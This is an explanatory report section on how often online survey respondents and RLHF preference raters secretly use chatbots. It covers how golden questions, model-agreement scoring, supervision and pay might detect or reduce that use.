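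Later estimates vary widely, partly because they count different things. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of the people surveyed had used AI to help answer open-ended survey questions. The sample was about 800 Prolific users, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The 34% includes anyone who had ever used AI this way, so it is bound to be higher than the share who use it in any one study.

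Two studies of single tasks on Prolific in mid-2025 found lower rates. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used keystroke records from 928 people and found that about 9% submitted text they did not seem to have typed, despite measures to deter this. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and flagged people who copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk.

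The 8% is four people out of 50, so the true rate could be from about 2% to 19%. The Mechanical Turk figure may reflect organised fraud as well as individual habits, since 41% of the workers there had closely related internet addresses. Neither study could confirm that a flagged person had used AI. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which 45% of people copied or pasted text. Pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use, so that figure is best read as an upper limit.

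Fully automated respondents can now pass nearly all standard survey checks, according to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*. Researchers disagree about how common these respondents are. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and reports detection rates of 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

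Both sets of figures could include false alarms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific funded the first study and built its detector, which outside researchers cannot examine. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 2% or 3% could still produce that result, so every detection outside Mechanical Turk could be a mistake. In the second study, distracted people at home may have failed tests they would have passed in person.

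Nobody seems to have published how often people who train AI models use a language model to answer. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors working on OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor told Cox that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Mercor, which employs some of these contractors, bans AI use and says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. This shows that some raters use AI, but a few anonymous accounts and a company statement aren't enough to estimate how many.

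The survey figures may not apply to preference pairs, because they come mostly from questions that require written answers, where a chatbot saves typing. A rater comparing two responses only has to click, so a chatbot saves reading instead. That saves a lot of time if the responses are long and almost none if they are short.

### What golden questions can still detect

If a company chooses golden questions because a reward model is confident about them, they will probably be easy for a language model too. No published study seems to have tested this directly, but some evidence supports it. Reward models are usually modified language models, so the same pairs are likely to be easy for both. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed less with people on text-labelling tasks where people agreed less with each other. People should agree most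 on golden questions, which have clear answers. In the summarisation project described earlier, two language models passed an attention check that 76% of paid workers failed.

A rater who copies answers from a model that is 98% accurate has a 98% chance of passing the earlier ten-question test, which 91% of careful raters pass. A pass still shows that a person or a model worked through those pairs, but not which one did.

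A bonus could even encourage copying. In the earlier example with two golden questions and a bonus of 0.5, the rater with k = 0.8 could gain at most 0.17 without copying. Copying the model would earn an average bonus of 0.48, so the rater would be better off copying unless the effort of doing so outweighed the difference of 0.31. Doubling the bonus would not solve this, because a rater who can copy will prefer copying whenever it is less work than reading.

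One result from Xu and Malkin's surveys seems to contradict the inference. Only 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of other people, although three leading chatbots all answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people used AI for the written answers and then clicked carelessly through the rest. But their figures imply that 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, compared with eight of the other 153 people, so the gap may be due more to the platform than to AI use.

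The keystroke study, which took place entirely on Prolific, gives their explanation some support. The flagged people outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations but answered questionnaire scales less consistently. They may have used AI where it helped most and hurried through the scales. Golden questions could still catch a rater who clicks at random and has a chatbot write the explanations.

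A company could look for golden questions that people find clear and language models get wrong. Rilla and colleagues suggest visual illusions and similar puzzles for surveys, but warn that some models may solve puzzles that others fail. Raters would also recognise such puzzles as checks if they appeared among preference pairs. Ordinary pairs would be less conspicuous, but the company would have to retest them on every major new model, and might be left with few that models still get wrong.

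Zhang, Pang and colleagues propose using the model's answers to score raters without any golden questions. Suppose that, among the pairs on which a model chose A, 90% of careful people also choose A on half the pairs and 30% do on the other half. Two careful raters will make the same choice on the same pair 70% of the time. If the company instead compares one rater's choice on one pair with the other's choice on another random pair from this set, the choices will match 52% of the time. The 18-point difference shows that the raters share information that the model's answer does not contain. A rater who copies the model always chooses A and matches a careful rater 60% of the time in both comparisons, so the difference is zero.

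The researchers tested this by replacing some raters in real datasets with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. On the preference pairs, a randomly chosen original rater outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time. With four other methods, the figure was between 65% and 70%.

Real cheats would be harder to find than the simulated ones, because the researchers knew which model the simulated cheats had copied. When they used a different model for the comparison, some of the copied model's influence often remained. Raters who form their own judgement and then blend it with the model's can also defeat the method. A careful rater whose tastes match the model's would get a low score too, so a low score is a better reason to review someone's work than to reject it.

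### Preventing copied answers

The simplest measure is to ask people not to use AI. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this in July 2023 by randomly assigning 720 Prolific workers to different versions of the summarising task. They estimated AI use at 27.6% among workers given no restrictions. A direct request reduced it to 24.0%, and a request combined with either showing the text as an image or disabling copying and pasting reduced it to about 16%. An indirect request, for summaries in people's own words, had little effect. The direct request also made even the summaries classified as human-written keep less of the essential information.

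The evidence from 2025 is less clear. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific to agree not to use AI, suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, which could easily be chance. When they disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of workers were still suspected of using AI, and 29.4% gave poor answers such as "yes" to open-ended questions. The restriction also removed the evidence they had used to identify AI use in the other groups, so they could not measure the restriction's effect precisely.

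Requests not to use AI may work better on AI agents than on people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial AI agents to fill in the survey. The agents completed it in 38 of 90 attempts, but in only 7 of 90 when it asked for answers without AI.

Companies can also have people review the work. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers on OpenAI projects must judge the overall pattern and not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work finished very quickly. This can help with written explanations, but when a rater only clicks on a response, there is no wording to examine. Speed may not help much either. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than other people, though the difference was not statistically significant.

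Checking raters' identity documents makes it harder for them to trade accounts. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that platforms such as Prolific also make automated accounts hard to sustain, because they track each account's devices and behaviour over time. One co-author works for Prolific and another has advised it. Even with these checks, a verified person can still open a chatbot in another window. Prolific advertises its participants as ID-checked, and the keystroke study's 9% figure came from them.

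Supervision is a more direct way to check who is producing the answers. Rilla and colleagues suggest live sessions or spoken answers on camera, and Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort. None of them tested the effect, and all these methods intrude on privacy. A company could limit the intrusion by supervising only a sample of the work. If a rater's choices match a popular chatbot's on 90 of 100 pairs without supervision but on only 70 of 100 similar pairs with it, the difference is probably not due to chance. But people may also read more carefully when someone is watching, so the company would need to compare the drop with the change in other raters' match rates.

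Better pay might reduce the motive to use AI, but its effect is still unknown. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, registered a trial with about 3,000 people on Prolific, due to end on 31 December 2026. The trial randomly varies base pay, bonuses, technical barriers and penalties, and its tasks include data labelling. If about 9% of people use AI, comparing two halves of the sample should reliably detect a reduction of about three percentage points. Money may not be the only motive. One dismissed contractor told Cox that the work was joyless and that they had "needed a little boost".

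### When raters may use AI

Some projects let raters use help that others penalise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a project in which annotators could consult search engines and leading language models while checking preference pairs. A rater who asks a chatbot to check a factual claim, then decides how much any error matters, may give a better-informed preference than one who relies on memory. Translation can also help raters working in a second language.

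A company that allows this has to decide which part of the judgement raters must make themselves. That limit is hard to enforce, because a chatbot that identifies an error may also recommend a response. Zhang, Pang and colleagues cite evidence that people rely too much on AI suggestions, even incorrect ones. The company could ask raters to choose without help first, then check the facts and choose again. If a rater switches from B to A after learning that the claim about the sea is false, the company can see what the correction changed. If raters also switch on pairs of poems, where there are no facts to correct, they are probably adopting the chatbot's taste.
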